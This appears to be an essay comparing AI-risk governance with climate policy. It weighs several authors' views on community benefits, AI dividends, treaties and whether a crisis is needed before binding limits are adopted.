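- Governments should guard against catastrophe even if it is unlikely.
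- Developers should give local communities real benefits. Local opposition has stopped or delayed about $156bn of possible data centre investment.
- The federal government should tax AI profits and invest some of the money in a permanent fund, as Norway and Alaska do with oil revenue.
- Policymakers should plan for displaced workers before the jobs disappear.

The second and third lessons could make limits harder to adopt. Resources itself observes that coal, oil and gas are usually popular where they pay for jobs and schools. A town that funds its schools with revenue from a data centre, or a citizen who receives an AI dividend, gains a reason to oppose limits. Help for displaced workers carries less of this risk if governments pay for it from general taxes.

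Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* (2023) is more optimistic. It notes that solar panels cost about 400 times as much in 1975 as in 2023. Campaigners spent decades building organisations and political contacts, so they were ready when cheaper technology made stronger policies possible. The essay recommends the same patience for AI, starting with small victories such as a rule requiring watermarks on AI-generated content.

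The two differ on how much time is left. Second Thoughts places the really serious risks in the medium and long term, while Resources calls for immediate action because some experts fear a catastrophe within several years. Patience worked for solar power partly because the clean product became cheaper. The essay expresses doubt that safe AI will ever cost less than unsafe AI, which weakens its analogy.

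It also predicts that AI safety measures will cost very little compared with rebuilding the world's energy system. That is plausible for testing and audits, but halting AI development could greatly reduce economic growth. Estimates of c therefore depend on which limit people have in mind.

In *Notes from the other existential risk*, a climate campaigner warns against relying on evidence to persuade people. Climate groups spent years producing better graphs and rebuttals, but more personal arguments worked better. AI safety advocates may be repeating the mistake. In a survey by Anthropic, 64% of respondents worried about job losses and only 27% about AI systems going rogue. The campaigner also thinks climate groups dismissed China too early, since it now makes more than 80% of the world's solar panels.

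Other people with experience of climate governance want legally binding thresholds for AI capabilities, and treaties that are costly to leave, as the Montreal Protocol is because of its trade measures. Thresholds are hard to set for a technology that changes so quickly. A sceptic could add that most comparisons with climate policy show how hard coordination is, but not how to do it better.

The sharpest disagreement is about crises. Wilkinson and colleagues think that rapid progress may become possible only after a disaster, as when the Chernobyl accident led to international rules on nuclear safety. The climate campaigner replies that Hurricane Sandy and the 2022 floods in Pakistan brought no comparable change, because a crisis also needs a strong movement and ready-made ideas to produce it. Several pauses and a voluntary accord followed the Hugging Face attack, but neither Congress nor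 the UN had adopted a binding limit by the November elections. Wilkinson and colleagues also stress preparation, and recommend that governments draft treaty texts and agree on which risks are unacceptable before the next crisis.
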